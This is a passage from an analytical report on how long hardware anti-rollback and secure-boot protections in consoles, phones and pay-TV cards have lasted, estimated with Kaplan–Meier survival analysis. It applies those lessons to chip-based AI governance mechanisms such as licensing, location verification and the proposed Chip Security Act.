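| Intel Xeon, 4th generation | attestation | January 2023 | October 2025 | 2.8 | attestation keys extracted | no fix planned |

The table has no separate row for the version check on the PlayStation 3, the original Switch or the original Xbox One because each lost it together with secure boot. A device can also lose the version check alone. For example, RTX 3060 owners could use a driver that Nvidia had withdrawn but could not run a driver of their own.

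An update fully repaired only one of the seven secure-boot breaks on consoles and phones, the Xbox 360's in early 2007. Sony partly repaired the PlayStation 3's. The other five will last as long as the hardware.

### Counting products that nobody has broken

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, accounts for both broken and unbroken products. Averaging how long the broken products lasted would ignore the unbroken ones. The Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering, has applied the method to 316 Android apps to see how long performance problems stayed in their code.

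The method goes through the ages at which something broke. At each one it takes the number of designs that had reached that age unbroken, *n*, and the number that broke then, *d*. The share that got through is 1 − *d*/*n*, and multiplying these shares gives the chance of surviving past that age:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all breaks up to age t

*n* includes an unbroken design only up to its current age. The Switch 2, for example, is evidence only about the first eighteen months of a console's life.

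The following calculation is original to this report. It covers the secure boot of the twelve console and phone designs in the table. It excludes the RP2350, which is discussed later, because the chip's maker paid people to attack it.

| Age in years | Event | Designs at risk | Share getting through | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Xbox 360 and original Switch break | 12 | 10/12 | 83% |
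| 1.5 | Switch 2 drops out | – | – | 83% |
| 2.0 | corrected Switch breaks | 9 | 8/9 | 74% |
| 4.1 | PlayStation 3 breaks | 8 | 7/8 | 65% |
| 6.1 | PlayStation 5 and A14 drop out | – | – | 65% |
| 7.7 | A12 breaks | 5 | 4/5 | 52% |
| 8.5 | A5 breaks | 4 | 3/4 | 39% |
| 10.3 | Xbox One S drops out | – | – | 39% |
| 12.3 | original Xbox One breaks | 2 | 1/2 | 19% |
| 13.0 | PlayStation 4 drops out | – | – | 19% |

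The chance of lasting five years is therefore

10/12 × 8/9 × 7/8 ≈ 0.65

and the median survival time is 8.5 years, the age at which the share first falls below half. The median of the seven broken designs alone is 4.1 years, so leaving out the unbroken ones would halve the answer.

Adding the five pay-TV cards lowers the five-year figure to 51% and the median to 7.7 years. The fourth DirecTV card is counted as unbroken at six years, based on the companies' own assurances and a little support from a Coding Horror reader, who commented that DirecTV had been "pirate free" since the HU card went out of service.

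### How far to trust the estimate

The sample has only twelve designs, so the standard 95% interval around the five-year figure is wide, from about 37% to 93%, and the estimates beyond ten years depend on just two consoles.

The result also depends on how one counts shared flaws. Giving each of Apple's nine broken chip generations its own row would lower the median from 8.5 years to 6.7. Even nine undercounts the affected products, because Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) also lists two Apple Watch chips.

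Selection probably biases the list in both directions. Some of these products are famous because somebody broke them, and nobody wrote about thousands of ordinary devices whose secure boot remains unbroken. But the list also omits some quick failures. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that hackers broke Nintendo's Wii almost immediately because its protection was nearly the same as the previous console's, and that more than a million Wiis ran unapproved software.

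The method assumes that designs that drop out face the same later risk as those that stay. The designs that drop out early here are mostly the newest, and if they are stronger than the old ones, the curve underestimates how long they will last. The method also counts a year in which nobody attacked a console the same as a year of hard work by several teams.

Secret breaks, by contrast, make protections appear to last longer than they did. According to DeBusschere and McCambridge, the hacker behind the Xbox 360's reset glitch first tried it in the autumn of 2010 and succeeded about a month later, but the public learned of it only in August 2011. The curve therefore gives only the chance that a protection has not been publicly broken.

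### Which condition failed

The following count groups the failures in consoles, phones and computer chips by the four conditions for anti-rollback. It leaves out the pay-TV cards, which had no version counter.

| What failed | How | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the key | key computed or extracted | PlayStation 3; server attestation keys | 2 |
| Counter that cannot go back | old record put back | iPhone approvals; iPhone 5c passcode count; Battering RAM | 3 |
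| Correct check that runs | mistake in fixed code or circuitry | Switch; iPhone A5 to A11; iPhone A12 and A13 | 3 |
| Correct check that runs | mistake in replaceable code | Xbox 360 timing attack; Xbox 360 factory mode; AMD microcode | 3 |
| Correct check that runs | fault injection | Xbox 360; corrected Switch; Xbox One; RP2350 | 4 |
| Minimum raised in time | minimum raised late or not on all units | RTX 3060; trusted applications on Android phones | 2 |
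| Coverage of the rule | old signed code that no counter covered | Xbox 360, Bad Update | 1 |
| None of these | flaw in the newest release | Xbox 360 hypervisor, 2006 | 1 |

The check itself failed in ten of the nineteen cases. Three classifications are debatable. One case involved an attestation key, which belongs to a single chip and can't sign firmware, and two of the three replay cases restored data instead of firmware. Reclassifying all three would still leave the check as the most common failure by far.

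Most breaks required more than one failure, and the table lists only the most direct cause. Genuine old software contributed to at least five: the iPhone approvals, the Android applications, Bad Update, and the Xbox 360 attacks of 2007 and 2009. Microsoft eventually stopped relying on the fuse count alone. DeBusschere and McCambridge report that newer start-up code on the Xbox 360 contained fingerprints of the two releases with the 2006 hypervisor flaw and would not load them.

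Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reached a similar conclusion about circuit boards in *SoK*, which reviewed more than fifty attacks, including the add-on chips for games consoles. They found that most resulted from poor security architecture or mistakes in implementing it, and that designers could have prevented most of them without new ways of detecting tampering. They also hold designers responsible for fault injection, because voltage and reset lines are also inputs that an attacker can control. That seems a little hard on designers, because several of the chips in the table had defences against fault injection that failed.

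### Reading a fuse and resetting it

Nobody publicly restored a burned fuse in any of these cases. The attackers got past the comparison instead.

The best public test of one-time memory is a contest on the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, self-contained computer chip) that costs about a dollar. Its maker, Raspberry Pi, launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its one-time memory. This memory uses antifuses, which start out disconnected and conduct permanently once programmed. It stores keys and settings, such as whether outsiders may connect debugging equipment.

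Nobody had won after a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reported four valid entries in January 2025, plus a fifth flaw found by Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip. Three of the entries and the hired team's attack used fault injection, and the results differ in what they did to the memory:

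| Finder | What happened | Effect on the one-time memory |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | the chip misread its settings and allowed debugging | misread |
| Marius Muench | the boot ROM started unsigned code | secret read by that code |
| Kévin Courdesses | the signature check examined the wrong data | secret readable by unsigned code |
| IOActive | a laboratory instrument made the stored bits visible | read directly |
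| Hextree | the chip failed to lock part of the memory | read, and open to writing |

None of them reset a programmed bit. Even the flaw that allowed writing would not lower a counter, because writing to this kind of memory can only program more bits. An attacker could use that flaw to raise the minimum version or exhaust the counter, which would harm the device's owner.

An attacker gains nothing by reading an anti-rollback version counter, because the counter isn't secret. Cullen's attack is more worrying because it makes a chip misread its one-time settings at start-up. The chip could in principle misread a version counter stored in the same way, even with every fuse intact.

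An attacker's ability to read antifuse memory matters when the memory stores keys. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimated that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to develop the method and then one or two days per chip. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but university laboratories rent theirs out. The demonstrated attack could not tell two neighbouring bits apart, though IOActive thought more work would make this possible. The company considered the extra risk substantial if all devices share a key, but small if each device has its own.

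Muench described his entry as a multi-month project with many dead ends, but the RP2350's secure boot still lasted only about five months, far less than the median console. A prize removes most of the delay before someone starts an attack, so five months may be closer to the time a capable attacker needs than the years that targets without a prize last. The RP2350 is also very cheap, and more expensive chips might last longer under the same prize.

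In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip that fixed four of the five flaws, according to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. Attackers can still read the memory directly. Chips already sold still have the flaws, but product makers can block two of the attacks by changing settings. For one of those attacks, this means giving up firmware updates over USB.

The company then offered $20,000 for a different attack, which recovers the firmware encryption key from the chip's power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported no winner after almost six months, and the company made the task easier. A reader commented that the bounty was "way too low to attract those with the skills and the will", which is a fair objection to most cases where no break has been reported yet.

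### The life of a fix against the interval between fixes

A single survival time is a poor measure of protection for a product whose maker keeps repairing it. Nate Lawson, a security engineer who helped design BD+, a copy protection for Blu-ray discs, suggested comparing how long a fix lasts before attackers defeat it (L) with the time between fixes (T). The protection works for a fraction L/T of the time, or all the time if L is longer than T.

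BD+ had a short L. Slashdot's *BD+ Resealed Once Again* describes a new generation of BD+ programs that stopped copying software in December 2008. One company that made such software had caught up by the start of January. A protection's maker can also let T grow too long. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) predicted a "gradual meltdown" for AACS, another protection for films on disc, because its operators were too slow to blacklist leaked keys.

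The same comparison works for DirecTV's cards and for an Xbox 360 bought at launch and kept up to date. Times are in years.

| Protection | Introduced | L | T | L/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV F card | June 1994 | up to 2.0 | 2.4 | up to 83% |
| DirecTV H card | late 1996 | about 0.3 | 2.2 | 14% |
| DirecTV HU card | early 1999 | about 2.0 | 3.2 | 63% |
| Xbox 360 at launch | November 2005 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98% |
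| Xbox 360, first burned fuse | January 2007 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 24% |
| Xbox 360, new bootloader | August 2009 | 2.0 | no later fix | falls every year |

DirecTV's cards held for at most 4.3 of the 7.8 years before the fourth card arrived, or 55%. That figure is too kind, because H cards went on working until October 2002 and HU cards until April 2004. From early 1997 to April 2004 there was always a hacked card that worked, so the system was secure for at most

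(2.0 + 0.3) / 9.8 ≈ 23%

of the period from June 1994.

For the Xbox 360, the protected time up to the launch of its successor in November 2013 was

(1.1 + 0.6 + 2.0) / 8.0 ≈ 46%

The reset glitch ended the series. For a console already in a home, T became the time until the owner bought another. Sony, by contrast, can send four updates in six weeks for flaws in the PlayStation 5's software, so even a short L may be enough there.

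Frequent small fixes can work even when each is easy to undo. Techdirt's *DirecTV Hacks Back Hacked Smart Cards* mentions someone the site knew who gave up during DirecTV's long run of updates before Black Sunday. This approach works against viewers who want to watch a film, but it would hardly deter an attacker with paid staff.

### What the long survivors have in common

Nearly all the protections that lasted a long time were their maker's second attempt or later. Microsoft designed the Xbox One after attackers broke the Xbox 360, Sony released the PlayStation 4 after an earlier signing key had leaked, and NDS made its fourth DirecTV card after the first three had been broken. But experience isn't enough, since Nintendo's corrected Switch lasted only two years.

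In these cases, attackers could also get much of what they wanted in other ways, either through flaws in the operating system or, on the Xbox One, through developer mode.

The Xbox 360's bootloader limit has lasted longest, largely because Microsoft's signature covers its version number. The limit on the system software, which lacked that protection, lasted less than two years.

The hardware of the IBM 4758 security module survived a well-documented effort to break it. Banks used this small, armoured computer to guard their keys and customers' PINs. A membrane around its electronics detected cutting or drilling, and the module erased the keys if somebody got in. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and "never figured out how to attack the hardware", he writes in *Tamper Resistance*. They did find mistakes in the banking program that most customers ran on it, which a programmer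 with access to the host computer could use to make the module reveal PINs or keys. The hardware is good evidence that a design can withstand skilled, determined attackers, but the module also had a formally verified operating system and its own enclosure, which would be impractical for most consumer chips.

### Whether newer designs last longer

Eleven of the twelve console and phone designs went on sale at least five years ago, so they can be compared at the same age. Of the three released before 2013, only Apple's A5 was still unbroken after five years, compared with six of the eight released in 2013 or later. This looks like a large improvement, from 33% to 75%.

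It could easily be luck. Seven of the eleven designs survived five years in all. There are 165 ways to choose three designs from eleven, and 46 of those choices contain at most one survivor. If the launch date made no difference, a result this unfavourable to the older group would therefore occur with probability

46 / 165 ≈ 28%

Adding the pay-TV cards to the older group brings this down to about 7%, but then the comparison is partly between cards and consoles.

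Comparing each maker's newer protections with its older ones is more revealing. Microsoft's went from lasting 1.1 years to lasting 12.3, and Sony's from 4.1 to more than 13, though the engineering may account for only part of these gains. Apple's A14 has lasted 6.1 years, but the A5 and the A12 were also unbroken in public at that age, so it has not yet outlasted either. The Switch 2 is still younger than the corrected Switch was when it was broken.

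## What chip-based AI governance asks of anti-rollback

Makers of consoles, phones and pay-TV cards used anti-rollback to protect their own commercial rules. Several groups of researchers now want AI chips to enforce or verify rules set by governments and treaties, and many of their mechanisms would reach the chips as firmware. One practical reason, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), is that a firmware update could reach some of the chips already sold. New silicon can take several years to reach production, and factories meanwhile keep adding to the stock of chips without such mechanisms.

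An owner who could restore old firmware would weaken some of these mechanisms more than others. Rollback would defeat an operating licence entirely, but it might only stop the chip from responding to a location check, which would itself be suspicious.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until the owner obtains another licence. The owner can carry the file into a data centre with no internet connection. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea for AI governance, and Petrie worked out a version for existing chips.

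The chip needs a meter for its own work. Kulp and colleagues listed energy, memory traffic and several other quantities it could measure. Petrie prefers clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are easy to track and roughly follow the number of operations in a training run. Unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, such a meter doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of calculation.

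Petrie estimated that existing chips could support such a licence within a year if they check firmware signatures, block rollback and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. The closest commercial system is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent. Customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on Intel chips they already own.

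Suppose that version 4 of a chip's firmware introduces licensing and that version 3 has no licence check. The chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, and the regulator wants to allow 30 days of continuous work:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles

The regulator signs a file containing this allowance, the chip's permanent device number and a licence number, 7. The chip stores the minimum firmware version (4), the number of the last licence it accepted (6) and a count of the cycles used so far. It checks the signature and the device number, confirms that 7 is higher than 6, then stores 7 as the last accepted licence number and resets the cycle count to zero.

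The device number stops the owner from using one licence on more than one chip, and the licence number prevents reuse on the same chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence number lower than the last one it used. The chip must also reject a number equal to the last one, or the owner could load the same licence again.

| Firmware version record | Licence and meter records | What the owner can do |
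|---|---|---|
| cannot go back | cannot go back | work for 30 days, then renew |
| can go back | cannot go back | restore version 3 and work without any licence |
| cannot go back | can go back | restore the old records and reuse licence 7 every 30 days |
| can go back | can go back | either |

In the third row, the chip runs current firmware and the licence is genuine, but the chip compares the licence with out-of-date records. Skorobogatov's attack on the iPhone 5c's passcode counter worked the same way. Restoring the old records about a dozen times would make one monthly licence last a year.

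The records also need different kinds of storage. The minimum firmware version changes rarely, so eFuses suit it. They could hold the licence number too. At one fuse per monthly licence, 32 fuses would last two years and eight months, and 256 would last 21 years. The meter changes far too often for this. If the chip saved it once an hour, five years of continuous work would use

5 × 365 × 24 = 43,800 fuses

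so it has to go in rewritable memory that the owner cannot replace with an earlier copy. An owner could also gain almost an hour of free work by cutting the power just before each save. The chip can prevent this by charging for each hour in advance, much as Apple's storage chip counts a passcode guess before checking it.

Anti-rollback can't make an owner install a fix, but the regulator could require one by making licence 8 work only with firmware version 5 or later. An owner who refused the update would then have at most 30 days of computing left. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar proposal, in which a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would block the chip unless both its firmware and licence were up to date. Requiring the update through the licence works only if the flaw in the old version leaves the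 licence check intact, since an owner who can switch off the check doesn't need licence 8.

The size of the allowance determines how often a regulator can intervene. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. In 30 days, 100,000 of these chips would perform

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ × 10⁵ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

This is the size at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. A monthly licence would therefore let a cluster this big finish such a run before its first renewal. Smaller allowances would give the regulator more control but would make a delayed licence more likely to interrupt honest customers' work.

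### Off-switches in the circuitry

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks, built from standard components, that each check the licence independently. Restoring old firmware would therefore not remove the check.

The blocks guard against reused licences with random numbers instead of a stored licence number. The chip generates a number, and the regulator includes it in the licence, as Apple does when it approves an iOS installation. The chip therefore stores no licence record that an owner could roll back. But the owner has to send each number to the regulator before receiving a licence, and the chip must never repeat a number. Some iPhones repeated numbers after Apple introduced its scheme.

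The thousands of blocks are meant to make physical attacks too slow. If an attacker needed one minute to disable a block and a chip had 5,000 of them, one chip would take about 83 hours and 10,000 chips would take 95 years. This assumes the attacker must defeat each block separately. A design mistake repeated in every block could expose them all at once, and the maker could not fix it with an update. Petrie proposes adding other kinds of block, which would reduce this risk. The design needs new silicon, so it cannot be added to chips already in use.

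### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence can only permit or withhold computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing more detailed rules with a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used. This "guarantee processor" could, for example, limit the computing in a training run, or let an outsider evaluate a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware against tampering. The design would be open source so that governments who distrust each other could inspect it.

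Anti-rollback is essential because the rules would arrive as updates. If governments tightened a limit in version 8, an owner who could restore version 7 would be back under the old limit. Loosening a limit is simpler, because governments can reissue the earlier rules as version 9.

Who can sign version 9 matters more. A console has one maker and one signing key, but a treaty has several parties. A government that held the key alone could relax the rules for its own chips or shut down everyone else's. One solution is to require a signature from each party. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research on issuing licences jointly for this reason, and the Caliptra design can already require a second signature from a chip's owner.

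The guarantee processor and its enclosure are still proposals. The IBM 4758 shows that engineers can build an enclosure that resists skilled attackers, but that module was small and did little computing. An enclosure for an AI chip has to let out hundreds of watts of heat and allow fast connections to other chips without leaving an opening for an attacker.

### Location verification

Export controls forbid the sale of some AI chips to certain countries, and smugglers get around them by sending chips through third countries. Location verification is meant to show where a chip is after the sale. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

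greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away, or 600 km if the signal travelled through the air at full light speed, so it cannot be in southern China, about 2,000 km away. A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location, because congestion or an indirect route could also explain the delay. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the position.

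If an owner restored firmware that doesn't answer challenges, the chip would fail the check and a regulator could treat it as missing. Restoring an old release with a flaw that exposes the private key is more dangerous, because the owner could then have another device answer from an approved data centre while the chip worked somewhere else. Updating the chip later would not make the stolen key secret again. AMD's method of deriving attestation keys from the firmware version would limit the damage.

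Location verification is the most mature of these mechanisms. Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and since 30 November 2026 it has required newer cloud companies outside the United States to run location-checking software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and communication delays. If a cloud company removed the software, Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped. The scheme therefore puts pressure on companies that want to keep buying chips, but less on smugglers who never intended to connect.

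### Attestation of workloads

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know how the others had used their chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe three levels of detail that chips could provide. Chips could report how much computing they had done, help a verifier distinguish AI training from other work, or provide evidence about a particular model or dataset. In each case the chip would sign its measurements so that the other side could check them without seeing the model.

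Old firmware does limited harm here, because the other side can refuse reports from it. But a treaty also relies on past reports. Suppose governments accept version 7's reports for a year and then discover a flaw that let owners stop the meter. They can insist on version 8 from then on, and anti-rollback will protect later measurements, but they still can't tell which of the earlier reports were true.

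The reports also have to cover every chip in use. One proposal would seal a fixed group of chips into a pod with fast internal connections and only slow ones to the outside. Another would limit how many other chips each chip can communicate with and let a regulator change the limit. That limit needs its own protection against rollback. If a regulator lowered it from 1,000 chips to 100, an owner who could replay the old authorisation would get the larger cluster back.

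Limits on connections have a further weakness, according to O'Gara and colleagues, because training can be divided between clusters that exchange only summaries of their results. A few compromised chips might be enough to link clusters that are supposed to be isolated. An attack that is too slow or expensive to repeat on ten thousand chips could therefore still defeat a connection limit, whereas an owner evading a licence has to defeat it on every chip.

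### Three adversarial settings

The protection a mechanism needs depends on what its owner is prepared to do. The CNAS report distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. CNAS also recommends introducing hardware protection in stages, which match the settings fairly well.

| Setting | The attacker | Protection | What anti-rollback has to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | spends little and is very anxious not to be caught | firmware licences on existing chips | an owner reinstalling old firmware by ordinary means |
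| Covertly adversarial | spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid being caught | tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections | physical attacks that leave no trace |
| Openly adversarial | spends very large sums and doesn't care who knows | hardware as close to tamper-proof as possible | laboratory attacks on any number of chips |

A large American cloud company would usually belong in the first row because it has contracts and a reputation to lose. In the second row, it is acceptable for the anti-rollback mechanism to fail if an inspector can discover the failure. This is hard to ensure because the console attacks that bypassed version fuses did not change the fuses. An owner who reinstalled current firmware before an inspection might therefore leave no evidence except marks from opening the case. In the third row, detection does not help unless another government is willing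 to act on it.

CNAS wrote that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions were typically not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms could close the gap in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, it suggested firmware licences as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Such places hardly count as minimally adversarial, so the weakest protection would be used where a stronger one is justified. That is defensible as long as the licences supplement export controls and don't become a reason to relax them.

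The think tank also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current AI chips. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 contest showed how much a modest prize can reveal within months.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was taking place, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

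Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, originally wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting, Reuters reported. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. As Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes it, the bill took up only the tracking. Its original Senate text defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism.

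Later drafts listed specific options. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, includes these:

| Option | How it works | Effect of restoring old firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | somebody periodically audits or counts the chips on site | none |
| Company attestation | a US-based or otherwise reliable company confirms that it still controls the chips | none |
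| Location signal | the chip exchanges signals with trusted landmark servers | the chip may stop answering, or a flaw may expose its key |

"Attestation" here means a statement by a company, not one signed by a chip. The Commerce Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers, so the law might operate for years without depending on anti-rollback. The amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside permitted areas) or location checks that need new hardware. This wording doesn't forbid such requirements, but it makes an early requirement most likely to rely on the protection existing chips already have.

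The Chip Security Act would require basic security mechanisms within a year of enactment, using techniques feasible on the day the law passed. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, and would then have up to two more years to require them. If the law passed in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be compulsory until December 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the first deadline is longer than the 180 days in the 2025 version. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrived.

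Part of the later assessment bears directly on anti-rollback, because the Secretary would have to examine how easily owners could tamper with each mechanism and estimate what it would cost them to do so at scale. The cost estimate is more useful, because an attack can be far cheaper to repeat than to develop, as it was on the Xbox One.

The bill's prospects improved in late 2026. It was one of three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. House Republicans then published the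 defence bill's text, dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) ("The US will tighten restrictions on chip exports to China") describes the bill's limits on sales to China but does not mention chip security mechanisms.

### Feasibility, kill switches and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November, that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's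 Doubts* (2026).

Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but there is other evidence that the basic idea can work. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud companies also weakens the argument that the idea can't work. The industry's stronger objection is that nobody has tested such a system worldwide, although advocates reply that a worldwide test requires deploying it first. Neither argument shows whether the system would resist an owner who attacks it.

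Nvidia has been much firmer in public about remote shutdown. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that graphics chips should have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access or control), mainly because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them too. He accepted optional software under the user's control, which describes a monitoring tool better than a compulsory licence. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which would make this disagreement explicit.

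CNAS maintains that operating licences need neither backdoors nor secret monitoring, because the owner knows about the licences in advance. That answers the charge of secrecy, but the owner still depends on the issuer, who can stop the chips by declining to renew their licences.

China raised the same concern as a buyer. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing also denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

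Anti-rollback makes this concern more serious, even if no backdoor exists today. A buyer who can reinstall old firmware has some protection against a maker who later adds a restriction under political pressure. Once an update raises the minimum version, the buyer can no longer undo it. The buyer can still refuse to install the update, unless the chip also needs a licence that requires the newest firmware.

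## What the record predicts against a state

Most of the people who publicly broke cards, consoles and phones were hobbyists, academics, pirates or employees of small security firms. A government can use everything they publish and add its own money, laboratories and spies. The survival times in the public record are therefore upper limits on how long the same protections would last against a determined state. But breaking one chip is of little use to a government that wants a hundred thousand, so it would also have to repeat the attack at scale.

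### Money, laboratories and an early start

The fullest public account of a government's work on commercial chips comes from documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency. The Intercept (2015) used them to report that researchers from the government-funded Sandia National Laboratories had presented attacks on Apple's products at a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA. The conference began in 2006, a year before Apple released the iPhone.

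In 2011 two presentations covered ways to extract a key that Apple builds into every device with the same processor. The key would have let the researchers decrypt the start-up firmware of a whole product line and look for flaws in it. Like the keys that leaked from the PlayStation 5, it would not have let them sign altered firmware. In 2012 the researchers gave a talk on the A5, the oldest of the chips that checkm8 publicly broke seven years later.

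The documents don't show whether either extraction worked. The researchers complained in 2011 that American intelligence was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them already public, and that Apple eventually patched them. A 2010 talk examined how agencies could use iPhone jailbreakers' methods. So even a very well-funded service relied partly on hobbyists.

A related programme received $35 million in 2012, had more than 200 staff, and planned to develop ways into 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. That is about $700,000 and four people per product. These figures are crude because the programme had other tasks, but the dollar figure is close to the $900,000 that the FBI reportedly paid to open one iPhone. At $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion. A state that spent the whole $35 million on breaking that one model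 of chip would add only about 1% to the price of the cluster.

Governments also have access to failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers open chips to find out why they failed. The Xbox One's designers assumed that nobody would pay for such laboratory tools to pirate games. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects states to be able to edit a chip's circuits and reverse engineer it completely. American prosecutors put a seller of Switch add-on chips in prison, and the pay-TV industry hired many of the laboratories that could have attacked its cards, but neither method works on a foreign intelligence service.

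A state's earlier start may matter most. A state with a reason to break an AI chip would begin when the chip went on sale, or sooner if it had the design. The two years Markus Gaasedelen spent attacking the Xbox One are therefore a better guide to how long a chip would last than the twelve years the console lasted. The RP2350 microcontroller, which had a prize for breaking it from the start, lasted about five months.

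### Stolen keys

Stealing a key may be easier than breaking a chip. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, argues that designers of governance mechanisms should expect states to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a theft of this kind. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had a secret key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft intended the key for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for almost any account on Microsoft's email service for organisations.

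Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, more than two years before the intrusion, but postponed the work. Makers who put off raising a version counter leave the same kind of opening. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using logs that came only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses to investigate, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

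Security companies link the same group to the 2011 theft of secret keys for RSA's SecurID login tokens, which tens of millions of people used. The Intercept describes how American and British agencies also stole large numbers of encryption keys from Gemalto, the biggest maker of SIM cards.

None of these keys signed chip firmware. A stolen firmware key could be harder to notice, because the email thieves had to use theirs on servers that other people were watching, while a government could load firmware signed with the stolen key onto chips in its own data centre. Attestation would still help if the boot ROM was intact and the owner had to submit reports, because the reports would contain the fingerprint of firmware the maker had never published.

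Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. A government agent at the chip designer, factory or packaging plant could hide a weakness in an entire production run. Inspectors comparing chips from that run would find no difference.

### A hundred thousand chips

The defender's main advantage is the number of chips an attacker needs. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A flaw in shared code prevents this, because an attacker who finds it once can use it on every chip that runs the code.

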